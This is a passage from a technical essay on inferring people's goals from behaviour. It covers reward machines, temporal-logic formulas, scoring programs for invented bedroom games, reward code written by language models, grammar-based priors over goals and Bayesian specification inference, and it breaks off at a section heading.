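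This gives three states. Adding a reward to each transition makes the automaton a reward machine:

| State | What the rest of the trace must still do | Step that changes the state | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Visit A and later C | A | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | Visit C | C | $u_A$ | 1 |
| $u_A$ | Nothing | None | – | – |

All other steps leave the state unchanged and give no reward. On the walk $\varnothing, \varnothing, \{A\}, \varnothing, \varnothing, \{C\}$, the machine stays in $u_0$ for two steps, moves to $u_1$ at the third, and reaches $u_A$ at the sixth, where it emits its only reward.

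*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines a reward machine as a tuple

$$\langle U, \mathcal{P}, \delta^u, \delta^r, u_0, u_A, u_R \rangle$$

Here $U$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of propositions. The function $\delta^u$ takes the current state and the propositions that hold at this step, and returns the next state. The function $\delta^r$ gives the reward for moving from one state to another. The last three symbols are the initial, accepting and rejecting states. The goal "A, then C" doesn't need a rejecting state, because the walker can always still succeed. If the goal also forbids B, a visit to B sends the machine to $u_R$, where it stays.

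The machine above gives a reward of 1 on reaching the accepting state and 0 otherwise. *FORM* (2025), a method for learning reward machines, uses the same convention. This works if the task ends there or if nothing later can undo the success. But for "reach C and keep out of B", the walker may reach C, collect the reward and then enter B. One remedy is to give a reward of 1 for entering an accepting state and −1 for leaving it. If the machine does not start in an accepting state, the rewards then total 1 for every trace that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other trace.

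### How large the machine can get

In the worst case, a formula of length $n$ needs a deterministic automaton with on the order of $2^{2^n}$ states. One exponential comes from recording which parts of the formula the rest of the trace must satisfy, since $n$ parts have up to $2^n$ combinations. The other comes from tracking a set of these combinations, because the trace may still have several ways to satisfy the formula.

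A goal that reaches this bound is "finish with the table arranged as it was at some earlier step". If $n$ propositions describe the table, the formula is

$$\mathbf{F}\Big(\mathbf{X}\,\text{true} \;\land\; \bigwedge_{k=1}^{n}\big(p_k \leftrightarrow \mathbf{F}(p_k \land \neg\mathbf{X}\,\text{true})\big)\Big)$$

where $\leftrightarrow$ means that both sides hold or neither does. In words, some step before the last agrees with the last step on every proposition. The formula grows only in proportion to $n$. But the automaton needs a different state for every set of arrangements that may have occurred so far, because any of them could turn out to be the final one. Three propositions allow 8 arrangements and 256 sets of arrangements. With five propositions there are over four billion sets.

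Ordinary goals produce much smaller machines. Visiting $k$ places in a fixed order takes $k+1$ states, and visiting them in any order takes $2^k$, one for each set of places already visited. For eight items on a dinner table, that is 9 states in a fixed order and 256 in any order.

An observer can also skip the formula and search for a reward machine directly. *FORM* describes how quickly this search becomes infeasible as the number of states grows. In the standard encoding, each candidate machine is a selection from a set of possible statements about its edges. A machine with $|U|$ states has $(|U|-2)(|U|-1)k$ possible statements, where $k$ is the maximum number of alternative conditions per edge. With $k=1$, three states allow 2 statements and ten states allow 72.

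Many methods for learning reward machines use observed rewards, which someone watching another agent's behaviour usually can't see. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) works without them, but inference is limited because the observer sees only the propositions and the environment may never allow some of the machine's transitions. For instance, if B is behind a locked door, the observer can't tell from behaviour whether the goal forbids B. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* shows which trajectories are sufficient when even the labels are missing, and reduces the data needed by requesting extensions of particular trajectories.

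### Goals that return a score

A reward machine can emit any number as a reward, but writing out its states is a clumsy way to say "one point for every ball in the bin". Davidson and colleagues designed a programming language for goals of this kind and used it to write down their 98 bedroom games. Each goal becomes a reward-producing program, which reads a trace and returns a score for how well the player met the goal. The language extends the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems, to cover elements of participants' games that the standard notation lacked. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

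Every program has a preferences section and a scoring section. A preference is a pattern of events to look for in the trace. An optional setup section lists conditions that must hold before play starts and marks which of them must stay true during the game. An optional terminal section gives the time, score or count at which the game ends.

A preference can take one of two forms. With *at-end*, a condition must hold in the final state, such as a watch lying on a shelf. With *then*, several conditions must hold one after another over an unbroken stretch of the trace. The main operators inside *then* are:

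- *once*: the condition holds at one state.
- *hold*: the condition holds at every state between the neighbouring operators.
- *hold-while*: the same, but other conditions must also occur along the way, in the given order. This can express that a ball touches a ramp while rolling.

Davidson and colleagues also translate these operators into LTL. A throw is *once* holding the ball, then *hold* while the ball moves freely, then *once* the ball at rest. In the notation used here, that is

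$$holds \;\land\; \mathbf{X}\big((\neg holds \land moving)\;\mathbf{U}\;\neg moving\big)$$

They give two slightly different definitions of this pattern. Their description of *hold* sets no minimum number of states, so a player could "throw" the ball by standing still with it in her hand. Their version of "until" requires at least one step of free movement, so standing still would not count. A goal can easily change in this way when someone writes it as a program.

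An LTLf formula applies to a trace from its first step, whereas a preference can match any stretch of the trace. The program can therefore count multiple matches.

### One game as a program

The throwing pattern below comes from a participant's game, and the other lines are illustrative. All of them are written in words instead of the original syntax, which is full of parentheses.

```
setup:       the bin is on the bed and stays there
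preference:  rugThrow, for some ball b and some bin h
               then
                 once  the player is on the rug and holds b
                 hold  the player does not hold b, and b is moving
                 once  b is at rest inside h
terminal:    the time reaches 300 seconds
scoring:     10 × count(rugThrow)
```

The line "for some ball b and some bin h" means that any ball and any bin will do, as long as they stay the same during a throw. The player may step off the rug while the ball is in the air, because only the first *once* mentions the rug. Another participant wanted to forbid stepping off the rug in a game where the player has to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

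The scoring section determines what counts as a success. Suppose a player gets a dodgeball into the bin three times and a golf ball once. She throws the golf ball while the dodgeball from her third success is still rolling around in the bin. The definitions of four of the counting operators give four different results:

| Operator | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| count | Matches that do not overlap in time | 3 |
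| count-overlapping | All matches | 4 |
| count-once | Whether there was any match | 1 |
| count-once-per-objects | Different combinations of objects | 2 |

The choice of operator changes what a sensible player would do. Under *count-once* she can stop after the first hit, while under *count-once-per-objects* she should look for a third ball. Another operator, *count-unique-positions*, counts the different places where an object comes to rest, and would suit Gareth Wild's project of parking in every spot. The scoring section can also combine counts arithmetically, for example by giving three points for a golf ball and subtracting one for a miss.

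To score a trace, an interpreter turns the program into a state machine, tracks the player's progress through each part and outputs rewards. It leaves out a few rare predicates. For these, Davidson and colleagues would rather miss an event that happened than count one that didn't.

### What people did with their own goals

Participants were asked to invent single-player games with a scoring system, so counting is prominent in the programs partly because of the instructions. People given a different task might have invented far fewer games with points, even though, as Davidson and colleagues point out, one can score any goal by rewarding its achievement.

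The instructions less easily explain the heavy reuse of a few structures, each made up of a temporal operator and the condition under it. The most common structure, with 62 occurrences, applies *hold* to the condition that an object is moving while nobody holds it. The three most common structures together describe a simple throw into a bin. People also respected physics without being reminded to. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

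Participants had a chance to play their games, and Davidson and colleagues recorded what they did in the room, so their behaviour can be compared with their stated goals. Of the 249 setups and preferences in the 98 programs, 226 were each satisfied by at least one participant's behaviour. But only 56 of the 98 participants satisfied every component of their own game, and 12 satisfied none. Some probably tried and failed, and some may not have bothered, since nobody paid them to play. The interpreter's omissions and errors in translation may explain other cases.

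This result is awkward for goal inference because an observer who rules out every goal that the behaviour does not fully satisfy would have ruled out the true goal for 42 of the 98 people. A scoring program helps because it can give partial credit to a poor performance, but the observer then needs some idea of how well people usually do.

### Generating new games

Davidson and colleagues used the language to generate games as well as record them. Sampling from a grammar with probabilities fitted to the human games was not enough, since only 11 of over six million sampled programs passed a basic coherence check, which required, for example, that a program use every variable it defines. Most of what the grammar allows is nonsense, such as putting the bin inside the ball.

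They therefore learned a fitness function, which scores how much a program $g$ resembles a human game:

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

Here $\phi(g)$ is a list of 89 features and $\theta$ holds their weights. (The supplement gives 50 features for the final training run.) Some features measure the length and depth of the program. Others detect redundant conditions, or check whether recorded players ever satisfied the conditions the program mentions. To create bad examples, Davidson and colleagues deleted a random part of a human game and regrew it from the grammar, 1,024 times for each game. The result is usually grammatical but out of place. Training then minimised

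$$-\log \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_k e^{f(g_k^-)}}$$

where $g^+$ is a human game and the $g_k^-$ are corrupted ones. The loss is small when the human game scores well above all the corrupted ones. Davidson and colleagues suggest using goal programs as a prior for inferring people's goals, though a fitness score is not yet a probability.

An evolutionary search then looked for programs with high fitness. To keep the results varied, it divided the possible games into 2,000 cells by features such as the number and type of throwing and stacking patterns, and kept the fittest program for each cell. The human games fall into only 47 of these cells. Davidson and colleagues call a generated game matched if its cell also contains a human game, and unmatched otherwise.

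One hundred people rated games of all three kinds on seven five-point scales, without knowing which kind each game was. They produced 892 evaluations. The table gives the average ratings for four of the scales.

| Question | Human games | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

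Matched games did not differ significantly from human ones on any of the seven scales. Unmatched games scored lower than both for understandability, fun and human-likeness. The matched games were not copies of the human ones. Davidson and colleagues checked which recorded play satisfied parts of each game, and only 7 of 30 matched pairs shared more than half of the relevant recordings.

I don't think the first result shows that the generated games are as human-like as the real ones. Raters agreed little with one another, and ratings this noisy could hide a real difference even though no significant one was found. The raters also read descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs for both human and generated games, so any charm in the participants' own wording was lost. This may be why even the real games scored below the middle of the scale for human-likeness.

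The analysis probably underestimates the gap for unmatched games, because it left out the ten with the lowest fitness. Some generated games had sensible parts that did not fit together. One matched game, for example, rewarded throwing balls but penalised landing them in the bin. The fitness function had learned many common features of human games but had no representation of why someone would want to play one. Higher fitness predicted higher ratings for fun and human-likeness, but lower ratings for creativity. An observer who used this function as a prior would tend to explain unusual behaviour as a clumsy attempt at something common.

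### What programs gain and lose

Compared with a formula, a scoring program can distinguish a good performance from a poor one and count successes without a fixed limit. It can also reuse a throwing pattern in games with quite different rules. These features help describe human goals, but they make the hypotheses harder to compare.

An algorithm can decide whether two LTLf formulas express the same goal by converting both to deterministic automata, reducing each to its smallest form and comparing them. This is impossible for programs in general. For any program P, one can write a scoring program that runs P for as many steps as the trace has and awards a point if P has finished by then. This scoring program is equivalent to "always award zero" exactly when P never finishes. A general test for equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can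 do.

The language for bedroom games has no loops, but this may not avoid the problem. Its scoring section can add, subtract, multiply and compare counts, so a rule can award a point exactly when the counts solve some whole-number equation. If players can produce any combination of counts, deciding whether the rule ever awards a point requires deciding whether the equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation. In practice, an observer can run two programs on the same traces. Any difference in score proves that the goals differ, but programs that agree on these traces could still differ on others.

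Davidson and colleagues assume that writing the games as programs also lost some information. They excluded six games as unclear or under-specified and two more as too complex to model, so the remaining 98 are those that best suit programs. A phrase such as "throw it from far away" has to become a definite condition, and two listeners might choose different ones. Davidson and colleagues see no obvious program for a goal like "I want to do well in school". They suggest representing such goals by a probability distribution over programs, or by programs with random elements. That seems right for disagreements about where "far away" begins, but it helps less with school, where a person may not yet know what doing well would mean.

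### Writing reward programs from behaviour

Much of the recent work replaces the specially designed language with Python and uses a large language model to propose programs. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers a reward function from expert demonstrations without a description of the task. A language model receives states from the demonstrations and from random behaviour, and writes several functions meant to give high values to the expert's states. The method then selects functions that separate the two groups well, gives the model the states they score incorrectly, and has it revise the code. Finally, it trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples, in case the agent has found a way to collect reward without doing the task.

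In four simulated movement tasks, agents trained on reward code written by GPT-4o earned between 77% and 97% of what agents trained on the true reward earned. This is good evidence that the code is useful for training, but weaker evidence that it expresses the expert's goal, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Although Python is a powerful language, each function takes only a single state as input, so it can't express "no bowl until the plate is down" unless the state contains a record of the past. State rewards could not separate the table traces that differed only in order for the same reason.

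Other methods use programs for different parts of the problem. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers Python programs that describe subgoals, their order and geometric constraints, and evaluates them by working backwards from a robot's planner. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment*, use scoring programs to infer goals rather than generate them. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, start from goals stated in English instead of inferring them from behaviour, but they also synthesise programs that detect events such as a bounce or a collision in raw simulation data. A library of such detectors could supply the vocabulary that is predefined in most goal languages.

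*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) leaves goals out. A language model proposes Python programs that describe how the agent chooses its actions, and Bayes' rule weights them by how well they predict what the agent did. This avoids simulating a planner for every candidate goal and suits routine behaviour, but it works less well when circumstances change. If the usual road from A to C closes, a program that only describes the usual route can't predict the walker's detour, whereas an observer who has inferred the goal "A, then C" can.

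## How a grammar assigns prior probabilities

Each of these languages contains infinitely many goals, so an observer can't give them all the same prior. Any fixed positive number, added up infinitely often, exceeds one. The usual solution is to turn the grammar into a random process. A probabilistic grammar attaches a probability to every rule, and the probabilities of the rules for any one symbol add up to one. The prior of an expression is then the probability that the process produces it, which Goodman and colleagues write as

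$$P(F \mid G, \tau) = \prod_{s \in \text{Deriv}_F} \tau(s)$$

Here $F$ is the expression, $G$ the grammar, $\text{Deriv}_F$ the sequence of rules that produces $F$, and $\tau(s)$ the probability of rule $s$.

For the map, suppose that "goal" expands into a place with probability 0.7, and into two goals joined by And, Or or Then with probability 0.1 each. The three places are equally likely. "A then C" uses one Then and two places, so its prior is $0.1 \times (0.7/3)^2$, or 0.0054. The table counts only the shortest ways of writing each goal.

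| Goal | Shortest expressions | Prior of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| A then C | 1 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.0054 | 0.0109 |
| A or C | 2 | 0.0054 | 0.0109 |
| (A or B) then C | 2 | 0.00013 | 0.00025 |
| A then B then C | 2 | 0.00013 | 0.00025 |
| A and B and C | 12 | 0.00013 | 0.0015 |

"A and C" counts twice because it can also be written "C and A". "A and B and C" counts twelve times because its terms can be written in six orders, each with two ways to place the brackets.

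An expression with $n$ connectives has prior probability $0.233 \times 0.0233^n$, so each additional connective, together with the place it adds, divides the prior by 43. Long expressions are individually improbable but numerous. The 27 expressions with one connective have a total probability of 0.147, the 486 with two have 0.062, and all those with more than four have 0.04.

### When the process ends

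The priors add up to one only if the random process is certain to finish. In the map grammar, replacing a "goal" creates two new ones with probability 0.3 and none otherwise, for an average of 0.6 new goals. Because this average is below one, the process runs out of goals to replace with probability one, after 2.5 replacements on average.

A grammar can easily fail this test, even with a seemingly neutral choice such as giving each of the five rules of LTL a probability of 0.2. "Or" and "until" each create two new formulas, and "not" and "next" each create one, so the average is $0.2 \times (2+2+1+1) = 1.2$, which is above 1. The probability $q$ of finishing satisfies $q = 0.2 + 0.4q + 0.4q^2$. The smaller solution, 0.5, is the correct one, so half of all attempts to generate a formula never finish.

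A grammar is called tight if expanding its symbols finishes with probability one. *The effect of non-tightness on Bayesian estimation of PCFGs*, by Cohen and Johnson, gives a test for grammars with several kinds of symbol. The test uses a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average number of symbols of kind j created by replacing one symbol of kind i. The grammar is tight if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below one, and not tight if it is above one. If it is exactly one, the eigenvalue alone doesn't determine whether the grammar is tight.

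When rule probabilities are fixed, it is harmless if a grammar is not tight and loses some probability to expressions that never end, because the remaining priors can be rescaled. Suppose we swap the numbers in the map grammar, so that a goal becomes a place with probability 0.3 and a connective with probability 0.7. Every finite expression then has 3/7 of its earlier prior, and the other 4/7 of the total probability belongs to expressions that never end. Dividing by 3/7 restores the original priors. Cohen and Johnson cite a general theorem, which Chi proved in 1999, that rescaling a grammar that is not tight always gives the same distribution as some tight grammar with the same rules.

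### Length penalties and description length

One can also penalise length directly. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues did this in their model of desires, and Velez-Ginorio (2021), in *Compositional desires as compositional programs*, gives a formula:

$$P(d) = \lambda e^{-\lambda O(d)}$$

The complexity $O(d)$ is the number of rules used to build the desire $d$. It is 1 for "C", 3 for "A or C" and 5 for "A then (B or C)". With $\lambda = 1.88$, this penalty gives the same ratios between priors as the map grammar does.

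With And, Or, Then and three places, the number of expressions grows by a factor that approaches 36 with each added connective. If the penalty is so weak that each connective divides the prior by less than 36, which happens when $\lambda$ is below 1.79, the priors add up to infinity. Velez-Ginorio enumerates desires only up to a certain complexity, so the total stays finite. But with a weak penalty, enumerating further shifts more of the prior to long expressions, so the prior depends on the cutoff. A grammar avoids this problem. If a place has probability $p$ and the connectives share the rest equally, each connective multiplies the prior by $p(1-p)/9$, which is at most 1/36.

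Taking logarithms turns the prior into a length in bits, $-\log_2 P(F)$. In the map grammar, "C" costs 2.1 bits and each connective adds 5.4. This is the length an ideal code would give the expression, since such a code reserves its short codewords for probable messages. Bayes' rule then becomes

$$-\log_2 P(F \mid \text{behaviour}) = -\log_2 P(F) - \log_2 P(\text{behaviour} \mid F) + \text{constant}$$

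The MAP formula therefore gives the shortest combined description of the goal and of the behaviour given that goal. A longer goal has a higher posterior probability than a shorter one only if it shortens the description of the behaviour by more than its own extra length.

Psychologists have some reason to build in a preference for short expressions. Goodman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacob Feldman in which the number of features in a logical rule predicted how hard the rule was for people to remember. The evidence for such a preference in goals is weaker. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues compared two models with participants' judgments, but both models had the length penalty, so the comparison couldn't show whether the penalty was needed. Participants also rated only the three desires that were most probable under the full model, so they had little chance to favour a long one.

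A plain length penalty penalizes "A then C" and "A and C" equally. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues suggest that each connective may need its own prior, reflecting how complex the idea is and how often it helps explain behaviour. This is simple to do with rule probabilities. An observer who thinks strict orderings are rare could lower the probability of Then to 0.02 and raise that of And to 0.14. The prior of "A then C" would fall to 0.0011 and that of "A and C" would rise to 0.0152, making "A and C" about 14 times as probable as "A then C" instead of twice as probable.

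### Many expressions, one meaning

"C" can also be written "C or C", or "C or (A then C)", because anyone who has done A then C has been at C. Among the expressions with one or two connectives, 36 mean the same as "C", and adding their probabilities raises the prior of "C" from 0.233 to 0.249. Eight longer expressions raise the prior of "A then C" from 0.0054 to 0.0065, and sixteen raise that of "A and C" from 0.0109 to 0.0129. Still longer expressions add a little more.

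A prior over expressions is therefore different from a prior over meanings. The difference is modest for these goals but can be very large for others. If we count only the shortest expressions for each goal, visiting $k$ places in any order gets $k!$ times the prior of visiting them in one particular order, because reordering the places preserves the meaning under And but not under Then. For eight items on a dinner table, the factor is 40,320. This happens even when And and Then have the same probability, a setting the grammar's designer probably chose to treat them alike.

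One response is to pool equivalent expressions by adding up their probabilities. This gives the exact probability that the random process produces a given meaning. Goodman and colleagues describe a similar step for ambiguous grammars, where one formula can have several derivations and its prior is the sum of their probabilities. For example, "A then B then C" has two derivations when written without brackets. Pooling by meaning is harder because the observer has to determine whether expressions are equivalent, which is possible for LTLf but not for programs in general.

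The alternative is to keep only one canonical form of each goal, such as the one with the arguments of And in alphabetical order and no redundant parts, and rescale the remaining probabilities. This shrinks the search and gives "A and C" the same prior as "A then C". Shah and colleagues get a similar effect with hand-designed priors over the order of subtasks. Canonical forms suit someone who wants And and Then to count equally, while pooling suits someone who treats the random process as a literal model of how people form goals. Neither prior is evidence of how often people care about order.

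An observer who only wants to predict the walker's next move doesn't have to decide whether to merge equivalent expressions. She averages the predictions of all expressions, weighted by their posteriors, and this already adds up the probabilities of equivalent ones. The choice matters when she reports a single MAP formula, because a goal's probability is divided among its equivalent forms, and each form can have a lower posterior than a less probable goal with only one form.

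### Averaging over unknown rule probabilities

The 0.7 and 0.1 in the map grammar are invented. Goodman and colleagues argue that any specific choice of such numbers would be ad hoc and would prevent a learner from finding better ones through experience. In their "rational rules" model, the rule probabilities are unknown, all settings are equally likely beforehand, and the prior of a formula is its average over all of them:

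$$P(F \mid G) = \int P(\tau) \prod_{s \in \text{Deriv}_F} \tau(s)\, d\tau = \prod_{Y} \frac{\beta(\mathbf{C}_Y(F) + \mathbf{1})}{\beta(\mathbf{1})}$$

The product on the right runs over the symbols $Y$ that the grammar can replace. $\mathbf{C}_Y(F)$ lists how often the derivation uses each rule for $Y$, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones of the same length, and $\beta(c_1, \ldots, c_k) = \prod_i \Gamma(c_i) / \Gamma(\sum_i c_i)$. Because the counts are whole numbers, each factor reduces to factorials. For a symbol with $k$ rules, used $c_1, \ldots, c_k$ times and $N$ times in total, it is

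$$\frac{(k-1)!\; c_1! \cdots c_k!}{(N+k-1)!}$$

Multiplying the probabilities of successive replacements gives the same number, if a rule used $c$ times among the $N$ replacements so far has probability $(c+1)/(N+k)$ of being used next. Each use of a rule makes it more probable, so the prior favours expressions that repeat their rules.

On the map, "A then (B then C)" and "A then (B and C)" have the same prior when the rule probabilities are fixed, because both use the place rule three times and a connective twice. Averaging over the probabilities of the four rules for "goal" gives a factor of $3!\,3!\,2!/8! = 1/560$ for the first expression and half that for the second. Favoring the repeated connective seems sensible, since a person who cares about order in one part of a task may well care about it in another. Averaging over the place probabilities as well would make "A then (C then A)"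 twice as probable as "A then (B then C)", which is harder to justify. An observer can avoid this by averaging over only the connective probabilities and keeping the place probabilities fixed.

Goodman and colleagues illustrate the prior with a learner who sees nine objects, each with four binary features, and must find a rule that separates five examples from four non-examples. In their grammar, a rule is a series of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a series of feature tests joined by "and". The rule "feature 1 is 0" misclassifies two of the nine objects and has a prior of 0.0035. (Their manuscript prints 0.0017, but the factors it lists multiply to twice that.) The rule "features 1 and 3 are 0, or features 2 and 4 are 0" classifies all nine correctly and has a prior of $5.9 \times 10^{-8}$. Replacing feature 2 with a second use of feature 1 raises this prior to $1.6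 \times 10^{-7}$. They use the higher prior for rules that reuse features to explain why human learners often attend to only a few features.

Each misclassified object multiplies their likelihood by $e^{-b}$, where a larger $b$ means that errors in the examples are rarer. The simple rule's prior is 59,000 times the complex rule's, but its likelihood is smaller by a factor of $e^{2b}$, so the complex rule has the higher posterior when $b$ exceeds about 5.5. Goodman and colleagues report results that agree with this. At $b = 1$, the two most probable formulas are single-feature rules with a posterior of 0.234 each. At $b = 6$, the complex formula is the most probable, with a posterior of 0.059, compared with 0.027 for "feature 1 is 0".

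The complex formula also shows how the probability of a single goal or concept can be divided among equivalent formulas. It has eight equally probable orderings, and the reported posteriors are consistent with counting each ordering separately. Together, the eight would have nearly half of the posterior probability, so 0.059 greatly understates the probability the model assigns to this definition.

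Averaging over all rule probabilities includes settings in which the process may never end. Cohen and Johnson prove that these settings have zero probability if the grammar is linear, by which they mean that no symbol can ever lead to two copies of itself. The concept grammar is linear, but the map grammar isn't, because And turns one goal into two. If all settings of the map grammar's four rule probabilities are equally likely, finite expressions receive only 37.5% of the prior probability.

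Cohen and Johnson describe three repairs: assigning the missing probability to an extra outcome, excluding the settings that cause the problem, and rescaling within each setting. These repairs are no longer equivalent. Among map expressions that end, they give single places 67%, 62.5% and 78% of the prior, respectively. Cohen and Johnson found that enforcing tightness seems to matter only with strongly biased priors or very small training sets. The second condition applies to an observer who has seen one person do one task.

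The observer can learn the rule probabilities from a person's earlier goals by adding the number of times each rule occurred to its starting count of one, then dividing by the total of all the counts. Suppose ten earlier goals together used the place rule 15 times, Then four times, And once and Or never. The estimate for Then is $5/24$, or 0.21, and for And $2/24$, or 0.08. The prior for the eleventh goal uses these estimates, so it reflects what this person usually wants.

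### Short in one language, long in another

All of these priors favor short expressions, but an expression's length depends on which operations are basic in the language. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, give the example of "red or square, but not both". In a language with only "and", "or" and "not", this becomes "(red and not square) or (not red and square)", which is much longer than "red or square". If the language also has a basic symbol for "one but not both", the two concepts can be written at the same length. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that neither concept is more complex than the other independently of the language.

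And itself can be left out of the goal grammar. Velez-Ginorio makes only Or and Then basic and defines And as an abbreviation:

$$\text{And}(d_1, d_2) = \text{Or}(\text{Then}(d_1, d_2),\ \text{Then}(d_2, d_1))$$

"A and C" has a complexity of 3 as written, the same as "A then C", but a complexity of 7 when written out in full as "(A then C) or (C then A)". This definition of And matches the earlier meaning for two places but is narrower for compound goals. For example, "(A and B) and C" accepts only four of the six possible orders, because C can't come between A and B.

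Suppose one observer uses the original map grammar, and a second uses a grammar whose only connectives are Or and Then, with probability 0.15 each, leaving 0.7 for places. For the first observer, "A and C" is twice as probable as "A then C". The second has to express "A and C" with three connectives, as "(A then C) or (C then A)". Even when the probabilities of both ways of ordering the Or are added together, this is 408 times less probable than "A then C". If each walk from A to C doubles the odds in favour of "A then C", the first observer needs ten such walks to become as confident that order matters as the second was before seeing any.

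The invariance theorem, a basic result about description length, limits such disagreements. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant $c$ such that the shortest program for any task in one language is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest in the other. This holds because a program written in one language can be run in the other by putting a translator in front of it. The translator's length is the same for every task, so with enough data the choice of language stops mattering. Piantadosi and colleagues say this comes close to resolving the problem.

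The theorem is of little help in goal inference. A translator of only 100 bits allows the relative priors of two goals to differ between languages by a factor of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, while a walk that doubles the odds provides one bit of evidence. The theorem also requires languages in which one can define new operations. The grammar with only Or and Then cannot define And once and reuse it, so each occurrence of And makes the formula longer, and the difference in length between the two languages has no fixed limit.

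### Priors fitted to data

If brevity depends on the language, researchers can try to find out which language people use. Piantadosi and colleagues taught participants more than 100 concepts, each a rule for choosing some of the objects in a set. Some rules concerned single objects, such as "red or green", and others concerned relations, such as "has the same shape as another object in the set". The researchers then built a Bayesian learner with imperfect memory and used it to infer the probability of each basic operation from participants' answers. Different sets of operations predict different learning curves, even when they can express the same concepts.

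A single connective, "not both", is enough to build every logical combination of features, but a richer set with redundant connectives fitted the participants' answers better. The answers also supported including "for all objects" and "there is an object", but not quantifiers over sets of objects. This is good evidence that a minimal grammar is a poor model of how people learn concepts. The same method could test whether And is basic in people's understanding of desires, a question that Velez-Ginorio and colleagues leave open. But it would measure which goals observers find easy to think of, and a prior for inferring goals should also reflect how often people have them. The two can differ. For example, nearly every cook wants to never burn the house down, even though that goal takes some logic to express.

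Goals that people have written down give more direct evidence of how common different goals are. Davidson and colleagues fitted rule probabilities to their bedroom games. These probabilities define a proper prior, but it is a poor one because this kind of grammar generates each part of a game independently of the rest.

Their fitness function does look at the whole program, but it isn't a prior. Adding the same constant to every score leaves its training loss unchanged. To obtain probabilities, one would compute

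$$P(g) = \frac{e^{f(g)}}{\sum_{g'} e^{f(g')}}$$

where the sum covers every possible program. Davidson and colleagues define all the features to lie between 0 and 1, so for fixed weights the score can't fall below some minimum. Each of the infinitely many programs therefore adds at least a fixed positive amount to the sum, which is infinite.

Multiplying by a tight grammar's prior solves this. The scores also have a maximum, so $P_{\text{grammar}}(g)\,e^{f(g)}$ has a finite total. The observer can compare two goals without knowing the total, because it cancels. A subtler problem is that training only compares each human game with corrupted versions of itself, which mainly teaches the function to detect parts that don't belong. Training gives much less information about whether people invent throwing games more often than stacking games, and a prior should reflect this difference.

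Large language models are another source of prior information, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people want. L\*LM, published in 2024, learns finite automata from demonstrations and an English description of the task. It queries a language model about whether particular traces are acceptable and treats the answers as labelled examples, so the model never has to write an automaton or estimate its probability. In the published experiments, adding the language description greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. But a wrong answer from the model can count against the true goal, just as a mislabelled demonstration would.

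A more direct approach would use the probability that a language model assigns to the text of a goal program. Unlike fitness scores, these probabilities can't add up to more than one over all finished texts. But they are probabilities of wordings, so the problem of equivalent expressions is worse here, since renaming a variable or adding a comment changes the prior of the same goal. They also depend on the prompt and on how often people write about a goal, and people may write about unusual projects far more often than they pursue them.

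Many recent methods, including some that write reward code from demonstrations, use a language model only to propose candidate goals. This also acts as a prior, because the method can't select a goal that the model never proposes, however well it fits the behaviour. If the method then ranks the candidates by fit alone, it gives them all equal prior probability, and a needlessly complicated program can rank above a simple one by fitting chance details of the demonstrations. Weighting the candidates by a grammar's prior penalises complexity, but still excludes any goal the model didn't propose.

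## Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations

Bayesian specification inference, a system developed by Shah and colleagues, combines a goal language, a prior, a likelihood and a search. They extended their 2018 version in a 2023 journal article. The method avoids most of the problems of infinite grammars by allowing only finitely many formulas. It returns a posterior distribution over these formulas because several can fit all the demonstrations equally well, as *Bayesian Specification Inference* explains.

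### A template with three kinds of clause

Every candidate goal has the same form:

$$\varphi = \varphi_{\text{global}} \land \varphi_{\text{eventual}} \land \varphi_{\text{order}}$$

Each part is a list of clauses joined by "and".

- The global part contains clauses of the form $\mathbf{G}\,\tau$, where $\tau$ is a condition that must hold throughout, such as "both wrists are clear of the centrepiece".
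- The eventual part contains clauses of the form $\pi_w \to \mathbf{F}\,\omega_w$. If the condition $\pi_w$ holds at the start, someone must complete subtask $w$ at some point. For example, if the menu includes dessert, the dessert spoon must reach the table.
- The order part contains clauses of the form $\pi_v \to (\neg\omega_w\;\mathbf{U}\;\omega_v)$. If $\pi_v$ holds at the start, nobody may complete $w$ until $v$ is complete.

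The observer knows in advance the propositions, the labelling function, the conditions that might have to hold, the possible subtasks, and the starting condition for each subtask. She only has to infer which clauses belong in the goal. For a centrepiece and eight pieces of tableware, she makes nine yes-or-no choices and chooses an ordering.

The order part has a clause for every pair, including pairs that are not adjacent in the order. If the large plate must come before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl, a third clause requires the large plate to come before the bowl. This clause usually follows from the other two. But if the menu needs no small plate, the clause requiring the small plate before the bowl no longer applies, and only the third clause prevents the bowl from coming before the large plate.

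The template can't express a choice between subtasks, so "visit A or B" is outside the hypothesis space. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that user-written templates limit what the method can express, and suggest adding more of the common specification patterns. They also note that the approach would work for other languages in which a goal is a conjunction of templates.

### Three priors over orderings

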